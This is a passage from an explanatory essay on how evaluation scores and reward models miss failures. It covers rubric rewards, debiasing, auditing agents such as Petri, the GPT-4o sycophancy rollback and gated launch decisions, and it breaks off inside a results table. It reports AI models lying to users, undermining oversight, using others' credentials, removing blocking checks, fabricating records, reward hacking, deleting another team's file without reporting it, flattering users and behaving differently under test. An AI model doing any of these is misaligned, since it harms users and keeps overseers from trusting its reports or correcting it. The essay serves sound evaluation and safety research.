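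ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group. This is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does judge success outside the training score. *Coverage* is the score on detailed rubrics of the kind that training optimises. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, another small open model:

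| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the weights or shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that summing the criteria causes part of the harm. But having a judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so the joint rule isn't essential. ProRubric's policy remained 17 points less appropriate than the model before any training.

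The paper attributes this remaining loss to the fact that points are still added across groups, which lets a policy trade one group for another. But in a variant that put all the criteria in a single group, leaving no groups to trade, appropriateness was still only 36.9, which counts against this explanation. That variant also gave the policy a weaker signal to learn from, which could also explain the low score. Still, the result fits Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the criteria leave out something that no way of combining them can restore.

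The paper also tested the rewards before training by editing the original model's answers. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed the score. Under ProRubric, the same deletion still lowered the reward by only 2.2 points. ProRubric was much better at penalizing unnecessary high-risk tests. Recommending one lowered the reward by 5.8 points, largely because of the failure clauses, compared with no reduction under the weighted sum.

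A simpler method, training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset, raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the original model's score and higher than any of the rewards achieved. The resulting model's HealthBench score also slightly exceeded ProRubric's. But this training lowered accuracy by about five points on each of two question-answering tests, one in medicine and one in science.

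### Dropping criteria and changing their weights

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria unchanged but randomly removes some of them, often 30% or 50%, from the reward at each training step. For example, a policy that has learned to open every answer with a tidy list gets no reward for the list whenever the criterion about organisation is removed.

They also judged success outside the training score. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded answers to separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The medical benchmark used criteria written by physicians. For the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge gave these scores:

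| Subject and method | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline late in training but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given 67.5, ten points more than dropout's late average. Dropout is still useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop, since finding the best point takes repeated checks with a judge that costs 20 times as much.

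Yang and colleagues' analysis shows why dropout can do only so much. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's result on criterion $k$ and the average for its group of answers, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. The answer's total advantage over the group is then $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of being dropped, the advantage becomes a random quantity with

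$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

Criterion dropout works only by adding noise, because GRPO rescales the advantages and so cancels the effect of the smaller mean. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from one heavily weighted criterion, which makes narrow tricks harder to learn. Dropout cannot restore a dimension that the rubric omits, because every random subset of the criteria omits it too. The medical policy did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped.

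POW3R instead changes the weights during training, giving more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. Yang and colleagues tested it on the medical task. Its late average was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for training with no repair, and it scored lower at every checkpoint they compared. They suggest that it concentrates the pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. Some of the team also helped develop POW3R, so they are unlikely to have set out to make it look bad, but they used its default settings and did only one run.

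POW3R looks better on rubric scores, beating plain GRPO by an average of 0.9 points in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026). The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a method could easily raise rubric scores while doing worse on outside criteria. The reweighted rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* didn't help on outside criteria either.

Fan and Yoon give an example of a fault that no weight can fix. Suppose a doctor needs to know where a patient lives, and the criterion is that the answer "considers the patient's location". An answer that merely mentions regional differences will get credit at any weight. Rewording the criterion to "asks for the patient's location" fixes this. Their method adjusts weights, but it also rewrites criteria and gives credit only for content that the answer contains.

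### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's omissions before a policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats these steps up to seven times:

1. An attacker model writes a bad answer that should still satisfy every criterion.
2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that its defect is real and serious.
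3. Another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria survive.

In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric checks for that error too.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics. Much of the gain depended on having the attacker write bad answers. When it only described possible defects, the figure was 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

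Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies and tested them on benchmarks outside the rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the original rubrics and 24.3% with the repaired ones. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%, so the repair added only 0.7 points.

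This is the most encouraging result for adding missing terms to a rubric, because the gains appeared in trained policies and remained after correcting for length and formatting. But the comparison covers only final results, so it doesn't show whether quality would start to fall with longer training, as it did in the dropout experiments. Yang and colleagues also call their evidence about reward hacking indirect.

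### Correcting several known faults at once

If removing one bias can strengthen another, developers could try to remove several together. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a reward model to predict people's preferences while discarding information about a chosen bias. A small second network uses the reward model's internal state to predict a feature linked to the bias, such as which of two answers is longer, and training penalises the reward model when those predictions are accurate.

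The method worked well in trained policies when it corrected only for length. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on nine tests rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, while a simple length penalty lowered it to 61.4%. On TriviaQA, where Lamparth and colleagues saw accuracy fall, the policy trained with this method scored 55.9%, and one trained with a popular uncorrected reward model scored 49.0%. Correcting carefully for length therefore doesn't have to make a policy less accurate.

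Li and colleagues also corrected for length and sycophancy together, after adding a flattering phrase to some of the training answers. The reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs was 67.3% without correction, 68.4% after correcting only length and 70.0% after correcting both. But each correction was weaker when combined with the other. On tests where the worse answer contained the flattering phrase, accuracy was 82.6% without correction, 88.6% after correcting only sycophancy and 84.4% after correcting both. They tested the combined version only on fixed answers, and by Lamparth and colleagues' proof, we can't tell from such tests what a policy trained on it would do.

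Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, trained policies after correcting a reward model for five biases: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They found the neurons in the reward model whose activity best tracked each feature, then fixed those neurons at their median values, which changed less than 2% of all neurons.

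Shinoda and colleagues trained two language models with each of two corrected reward models. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by between 0.4 and 4.4 points in all four combinations, and the ordinary win rate rose in three. A simple length penalty also raised the length-controlled rate in all four, but it always lowered the ordinary rate. The five corrections didn't all succeed. Both reward models became slightly worse at recognising good answers with fewer paragraphs, and the researchers suspect that the corrections interfere with one another.

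The strongest evidence for targeted repair comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

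The best methods significantly reduced the failures and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues found that the improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, to audits of longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests. Where developers can measure a failure well, they may soon be able to automate much of the work of reducing it.

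### Failures nobody has described

Each of these repairs targeted a known failure. A new benchmark for deception shows whether a repair reduces deception in general, but a repair could pass it and still make something else worse. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by checking general abilities and several kinds of failure together, which would reveal a side effect on anything they measured.

Lamparth and colleagues' experiment shows how easily such checks can miss a side effect. If they had measured only length and MMLU, the penalty would have looked like a complete success. None of the 30 methods they reviewed included a measurement of trained policies' confidence, even though optimization was likely to shift toward it. They acknowledge that their recommended test can rule out a shift only to the features that developers choose to measure.

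Overall judgements provide some protection against faults that nobody listed, because a judge can still object to them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, judges without a rubric did this when they marked the trained policy down. If a repair had caused some obvious and common new fault, Shinoda and colleagues' win rates would probably have fallen. But a judge who compares two answers can't see every kind of fault. Overconfidence, for example, may only show over many answers, when a model turns out to be wrong far more often than its answers suggest.

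Some repairs don't require anyone to identify the failure first. Rubric Dropout makes it harder to learn any trick that depends on a single criterion, and stopping early limits every kind of exploitation, including kinds nobody has noticed. Neither improves the policy on dimensions the rubric omits. RubricArmor can find new omissions and add them to the rubric, but in its main experiments one language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both wrote the bad answers and judged whether their defects were serious. If that model doesn't classify something as a defect, the rubric will still omit it after all seven rounds.

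## How can evaluators find what their score does not measure?

Every method of finding omissions shares RubricArmor's limit to some degree. How much the limit matters depends on whether anyone has already thought of the missing dimension.

The developer of the coding assistant may know that users want readable code but have no measure of readability. The developer can check whether the score still responds to readability by making some working code harder to read and scoring it again. This check is only possible for qualities the developer has thought of. Suppose the assistant tends to delete comments that explain why the code avoids an obvious shortcut. The tests still pass, and the developer may not learn that users value these comments until a programmer takes the shortcut and breaks something.

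To find such a dimension earlier, someone has to examine the assistant's work without a fixed list of faults. The developer can ask users for overall verdicts with reasons, pay people to search for failures, or have AI agents search for them. These methods can find dimensions that nobody has named as well as familiar ones, but only if the person or model that sees a failure recognises it as one.

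### Comparing the score with people's verdicts

Evaluators can compare a score with holistic judgement in five steps:

1. Sample some outputs at random and some from those with the highest scores, and keep the two groups separate.
2. Ask people who would have to use the work for an overall verdict and their reasons, in their own words. Don't show them the score.
3. Find the disagreements, which are high-scoring outputs that people reject and low-scoring outputs that they accept.
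4. Group the reasons for those verdicts into candidate dimensions.
5. Test each candidate on a fresh sample.

The random group shows how common each fault is in ordinary output. The highest scorers matter because selection and training produce more outputs like them. Researchers found COMET's weakness with numbers this way, when they used COMET to choose translations. Because high scores are partly luck, the best-scoring outputs will usually be somewhat worse than their scores suggest even if the score omits nothing, so a gap between score and quality doesn't by itself show that a dimension is missing. The written reasons help evaluators tell whether one is.

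Reviewers shouldn't see the score, because they might look less hard for faults in an edit they know passed every test. They should comment in their own words, because a form with boxes for correctness and style will mostly collect complaints about those two things. Including some work already known to be good, as METR did in its maintainer reviews, shows how often reviewers reject good work.

The fourth step also separates omissions from bad measurement. "It crashes on an empty file" is a complaint about correctness, which the tests are meant to measure, while "I can't tell what this function is for" is about a dimension the tests omit.

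Suppose reviewers reject 40 of the 100 top-scoring edits, and 15 of the rejections mention deleted comments. The developer draws 200 new edits that pass every test. One group marks which edits delete useful comments, and another gives overall verdicts. If the second group accepts 70% of the edits that keep the comments but only 35% of those that delete them, the score is probably missing something, because all 200 edits have the same score.

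The fresh sample matters because a long list of candidates will usually include some that look important by chance. If a developer tests 20 irrelevant candidates independently, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to matter is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Plausible candidates can still fail at this stage. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) looked for undesirable preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on a leading benchmark. Language models proposed the candidates, and 17 passed both a statistical check on separate data and a manual review. Only 10 of the 17 held up on a final set of unseen prompts. The final test was stricter than the earlier statistical check, so some of the other seven may be real but weak.

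Their results also suggest sampling each important kind of task separately, because an overall average can hide a preference that appears in only some kinds. Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred answers with lists when users asked for how-to guides, but showed no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts.

### Changing one quality at a time

A *controlled edit* changes one quality of an output, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the score moves. If a developer renames every variable in a program to a meaningless letter and the pass rate stays the same, the pass rate ignores variable names. A reward model responds at least slightly to almost any change, so evaluators have to average over many pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues define the strength of a reward model's preference for a quality as

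$$\text{average of } \big[R(\text{answer with the quality}) - R(\text{answer without it})\big]$$

They count the quality as a bias if this number is positive and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answer without that quality. Language models write both versions of each answer. The later tests use rewriting models from three different companies to make it less likely that an accidental change explains the result.

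After testing the first candidates, a language model suggests variations on the most promising ones, and the process repeats. One line of candidates began with a single answer that happened to contain a typing error:

| Quality tested | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
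| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first guess was wrong, since the reward model gave lower scores for typing errors, but testing variations on it revealed that the model gave higher scores for extra spaces, which few people would have thought to test. More worryingly, Wang and colleagues' search also found that when users asked about events that never happened, adding specific false details to the answer raised the reward by an average of 2.52, although the judge chose that version only 16% of the time.

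*RewardExplainer* uses controlled edits to train a model that explains a reward model's preferences. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start with two answers to the same prompt that received different rewards, and then take these steps:

1. A language model called the explainer suggests what the reward model might be rewarding, such as restating the user's question.
2. Another model adds that quality to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
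3. The suggestion passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.
4. He and colleagues train the explainer to favour the kinds of suggestion that passed.

After this training, 38–48% of the explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without the training, 35–38% of GPT-4o's suggestions did. If any movement in the right direction counts as a pass, edits with random effects would pass in both directions about a quarter of the time. So the method helps, but more than half of its plausible explanations still fail, and an evaluator who accepted them without testing them through edits would often be misled.

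He and colleagues used just 50 pairs of answers to identify six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, adding related topics, assertive phrasing and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. GPT-5.5 helped decide which preferences counted as biases, and some of these are debatable. For example, a precise statement of uncertainty is useful if it is accurate.

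They then retrained the reward model on examples in which the worse answer had one of these qualities. Its score on a benchmark of tricks that exploit reward models rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. Both results were measured on fixed answers, and biases can still shift when a policy trains on the retrained model's reward.

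Both of these methods find qualities that a reward model wrongly rewards. They are poorly suited to finding a quality that it doesn't measure, because such a quality can't explain why one answer scored higher than another. Wang and colleagues' definition excludes these cases because it requires the reward to rise. The same edits could reveal omissions if evaluators looked for ones that make an answer much worse according to the judge but barely change its reward. Evaluators could get ideas for these edits from people's written reasons for rejecting high-scoring work.

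An unchanged score is good evidence that it omits a quality only if the edit changed that quality. A changed score doesn't prove that the quality has enough weight, as the retrained version of COMET showed.

### What a clean sample rules out

Evaluators who find no failures in a random sample may conclude that failures are very rare. How rare depends on the size of the sample. If a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of outputs, the chance that $n$ independent outputs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

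$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 300 clean outputs, it gives a rate of about 1%. A company whose assistant makes a million edits a month could therefore review 300 of them, find nothing wrong, and still have 10,000 failures a month.

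The rule assumes that the outputs are independent and come from the same population as the ones people will use. If failures cluster in particular projects, 30 edits from each of ten projects provide less information than one edit from each of 300 projects. A sample taken before a round of training doesn't show how often the system fails afterward.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognise the failure. If they notice it only a fraction $q$ of the time, the limit becomes roughly $3/(nq)$. With 300 outputs and a one-in-five chance of noticing, the true rate could be as high as 5%. If nobody has thought of the dimension and the failure doesn't strike reviewers as a fault, $q$ is zero and the clean sample sets no limit.

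### Paying people to find mistakes

Random sampling can be an impractical way to find failures, even ones that reviewers would recognise at once. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a company that uses a classifier to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hate speech pages and 95% of harmless ones. It then misses hate speech on one page in 20,000. Checkers would have to read about 20,000 pages, on average, to find one miss, and about 1,000 of those would be harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, they would have to read about 60,000 pages, by the rule of three.

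Companies often check the cases a classifier is least confident about. This finds more errors, but most of them are near misses. Attenberg and colleagues focused on cases where the classifier is confident but wrong, which they call *unknown unknowns*. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to submit web pages that the classifier would misclassify.

Getting the incentives right took several attempts. At first, workers waited up to a few hours for other people to check their submissions, so they couldn't tell whether they were succeeding. When the system showed the classifier's answer immediately, workers submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version asked for the two kinds of error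 separately and paid up to 50 cents per error, with more for errors the classifier was more confident about. The payment was itself a proxy, and its early versions left out how serious an error was.

In the final version, 27% of the pages submitted against the hate-speech classifier exposed an error. When student interns inspected a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels, they found errors in 9%. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

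These percentages measure how productive each search was, not how often the classifiers fail. Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had found only unrelated oddities. A new model trained on some of the workers' finds could classify the rest fairly accurately, so the finds had patterns in common. But a model trained on the workers' finds was little use on the errors from the interns' sample, and vice versa. The two kinds of search therefore found different failures, so a company would have reason to do both.

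The company in this example had already named hate speech as a concern, and the search could reveal kinds of it that the classifier's builders had never considered. The developer of a coding assistant could look for concerns it has not yet named by paying people for edits that pass every test but that a maintainer rejects for any reason. This would bring back the problem of slow feedback, because a computer can run the tests in seconds but a maintainer needs time to read the code.

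Searchers may also do better if they know something about how the system decides. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes an algorithm that learns simple rules approximating when a model is confident. Workers then see one of these rules and use it to guide their search.

### Auditing by AI agents

AI agents can search for failures much faster than people. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a free tool that uses three models. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. An *auditor* model then plays the user and invents the files and tools that the *target* model sees. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions. One dimension is a catch-all for anything concerning, so the judge can record a failure that nobody listed.

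Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. In the audits, models lied to users, undermined oversight and helped with misuse. Some also tried to report wrongdoing by their simulated employers to outsiders. Anthropic then varied one feature of the scenario at a time. Some models still reported the employer when its supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests they were responding partly to the way the story was told.

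Petri still depended on people for ideas, since Anthropic found that the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic added 70 scenarios and invited outsiders to contribute more. It has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, and says that Petri now works with Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. Together, the tools suit evaluators who want to search broadly and then investigate what they find.

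Other developers have found serious failures this way. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using credentials that weren't theirs, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records without telling the user. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) adds that such results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

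In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly Petri's results depend on the information given to the auditor. They audited coding agents for *reward hacking*, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. With one pair of auditor and target models, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the benchmark, without the records, produced most of that increase.

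The target model within each pair stayed the same, so these changes came from the audit. Neither kind of extra information had a consistent effect on the scores for sycophancy or following harmful instructions. A transcript of real misbehaviour is therefore evidence that a failure is possible, but developers can't read the average score as the failure's frequency, because a low score may only mean that the auditor lacked the information needed to find it.

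An audit can also find no misbehavior because its scenario didn't work. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic by surrounding the opportunity to misbehave with mundane material, some models overlooked the opportunity. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

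Auditors also raise false alarms. Anthropic warns that its judge sometimes flags harmless behaviour and may miss subtle problems. Early judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned against explicit instructions, apparently because it contained something else worth reporting. Adding extra categories, such as "disappointing behaviour", seemed to reduce these errors. As a judge, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models more leniently than the other judges did. In Slater and colleagues' study, three judges from different companies agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

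The most detailed figures on false alarms come from *Audit Without Verification* (2026), which tested AI auditors on work done by chains of AI agents. The auditors knew that a defect might or might not exist. In 7,996 cases where the work was sound and no agent had reported a problem, they claimed no defects. By the rule of three, their false-alarm rate in such cases is probably below 0.04%.

The auditors did much worse when an earlier agent had raised a false alarm. They then claimed a defect in 35% of the sound cases from chains running GPT-4.1 Mini, and in 75% of those from chains running Claude Haiku 4.5. In the Claude chains, they claimed a defect in only 40% of the cases that had one. When the instructions falsely stated that someone had introduced a defect, auditors agreed in 62% and 83% of sound cases where no agent had raised an alarm. Evaluators should therefore hide other agents'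 conclusions from auditors, for the same reason that human reviewers shouldn't see the score. They should also have someone check each alarm against the work itself.

### Metrics that make the same mistake

Checking one metric against another takes less work than any of these searches, but two metrics can agree because they share an error. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a paper on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers look for *circuits*, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They score a candidate circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network and measuring how closely the output still matches the full network's.

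Geng and colleagues used three metrics of this kind to compare pairs of equally large circuits from language models. They counted a circuit as better if it reproduced the full network's behaviour more closely on new prompts. In 151,605 comparisons between circuits they made by editing known ones, the main metric ranked the worse circuit higher 26,937 times. Both of the other metrics made the same mistake in 5,809 of these cases, or about 22%. In 2,378 of the shared mistakes, the higher-ranked circuit was at least five percentage points worse. All three metrics were also wrong in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits found by automated search.

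A second and third metric would therefore have given some warning of most of the main metric's errors, so they are worth having. But agreement among all three didn't guarantee the right choice, probably because they all relied on the same altered signals. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals, the main metric ranked the better circuit higher in 96 of 100 selected cases. They selected persistent errors and tried up to 50 restorations for each, so the 96% doesn't estimate how common this cause is among all errors. It does show that changing the formula can leave an error in place when the fault is in the data that every formula uses.

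Different metrics can also leave out the same thing. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested metrics of whether a neural network has captured the separate factors behind its data, such as the temperature and voltage behind a set of sensor readings. They constructed representations with known faults instead of training networks, so any undeserved score had to come from the metric. One common metric, DCI-D, still gave a perfect score after they removed nine of the ten factors, because it checks only that each part of the representation tracks no more than one factor. Another, $R^2$, withstood their other main tests but also failed to detect the removal, so an evaluator who used it to check DCI-D would have found nothing wrong.

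A second measure is more informative if it draws on different information from the first. Three sets of tests written by the same language model may all fail to cover empty files, and none of them will detect a deleted comment. A programmer who has to maintain the code might notice both problems.

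## How should evaluators decide when the score cannot see a failure?

People sometimes notice a problem that no measurement shows and that they can describe only vaguely. In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide what to do about such a problem in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

### An update that passed its tests

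OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

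OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal, and three changes each add 0.4 points for flattery. With one or two of the changes, the flattering answer still loses points overall. With all three it gains 0.2, so testing each change separately wouldn't reveal the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that trained the model without the thumbs ratings, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

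Before the launch, the model generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests of its abilities and behaviour. It also looked good in A/B tests, which gave a small number of users the new version and tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

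The A/B tests were a weak check on this update because they relied partly on thumbs ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so it would tend to do well on the tests.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched anyway because the users in the trial liked the new version, and it now calls this the wrong decision.

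Stopping whenever a tester feels uneasy would also delay some sound updates. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they object to 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so an update they object to has a 23% chance of being faulty. Blocking all 35 is worthwhile if launching a faulty update does more than 27/8, or about 3.4, times as much harm as delaying a sound one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the harm could easily have been that much greater. OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days while testers worked out what was bothering them.

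OpenAI then changed its review rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which requires a new measurement as well as a new weight.

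OpenAI made these promises while it was still adding the sycophancy tests. The best evidence that the tests work would be a record of the launches OpenAI stopped because of them and the sycophancy they missed. Outside tests of released models can show how sycophantic those models are, but not whether OpenAI's own tests caused any improvement.

### Sums, gates and profiles

After measuring a dimension, evaluators still have to choose how it should affect their decision. Suppose a developer rates a chatbot out of 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and candour (its willingness to disagree with the user). The developer could approve an update if its total score beats the current model's, or use a gate that requires at least 6 on every dimension.

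| | Helpful | Accurate | Candid | Sum | Decision by sum | Decision by gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | | |
| Update A | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 | Approve | Reject |
| Update B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | Reject | Approve |
| Update C | 9 | 9 | 5.9 | 23.9 | Approve | Reject |

Update A, which flatters its users, passes under the sum because its gains in helpfulness and accuracy make up for its loss of candour. A weight above 1.25 on candour would reverse this decision, but the weight would have to be 6 to reject every update with candour below 6. An update scoring 7 for helpfulness, 2 for accuracy and 8 for candour would then beat the current model, because a large weight that protects one dimension leaves the others unprotected.

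The gate has different faults. It approves update B, which is worse than the current model overall, so a developer would want to check the sum as well. It also rejects update C for missing the minimum by 0.1, which could be measurement error. If the candour ratings have a standard error of 0.3, a model whose true candour is 6.2 will fail about a quarter of the time. Adding gates makes it more likely that a sound model will be rejected. If such a model has a 95% chance of passing each of 17 independent gates, it has only a 42% chance of passing them all.

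Gates are most useful under optimisation pressure, because they replace a dimension's floor with a higher one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, optimising revenue and engagement alone gives a true value of 14.1. If the designers also require diversity and well-being to be at least 3, the optimiser leaves both at 3 and raises revenue and engagement to 6.40 each, for a true value of 18.8. Minimums of 5 give the best possible value, 20, and minimums of 7 give 16. The designers can therefore set the minimums quite badly and still do better than they would without them. They also don't need exact measurements, only a way to tell whether each dimension meets its minimum. But an optimiser will usually do no more than the gate requires, as in this example.

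A system can pass some gates without being useful. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would pass a gate that requires it to refuse dangerous requests, but it would fail people who need help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to measure compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones together. With a gate on each, a chatbot couldn't pass just by refusing everything.

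The developer could also publish the three ratings as a *profile*, without a total or a verdict. A profile keeps information that a total would hide, and people can use it according to their needs. A teacher might reject update A, while somebody who only wants help with spreadsheet formulas might prefer it. But a profile takes more work to read, many readers will look only at the number they recognise, and the developer still has to decide whether to launch.

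None of these rules on its own would have stopped the GPT-4o update, because there was no rating for candour. Without the candour column, update A scores 10 and 9, beats the current model on both ratings and passes every gate. OpenAI's new policy addresses this by letting testers' judgement block a launch, even if no one has measured the failure yet.

### Cheating rates as a separate score

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, is a profile of this kind. It publishes separate results from 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team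 was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The two models that led Epoch's capabilities index in November have different cheating rates, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A capability ranking wouldn't show this difference. Here are some of the tracker's other results, with lower numbers being better:

| Model | Cheating | Success of attacks seeking help with chemical weapons | Success of attacks seeking help with biological weapons |
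|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

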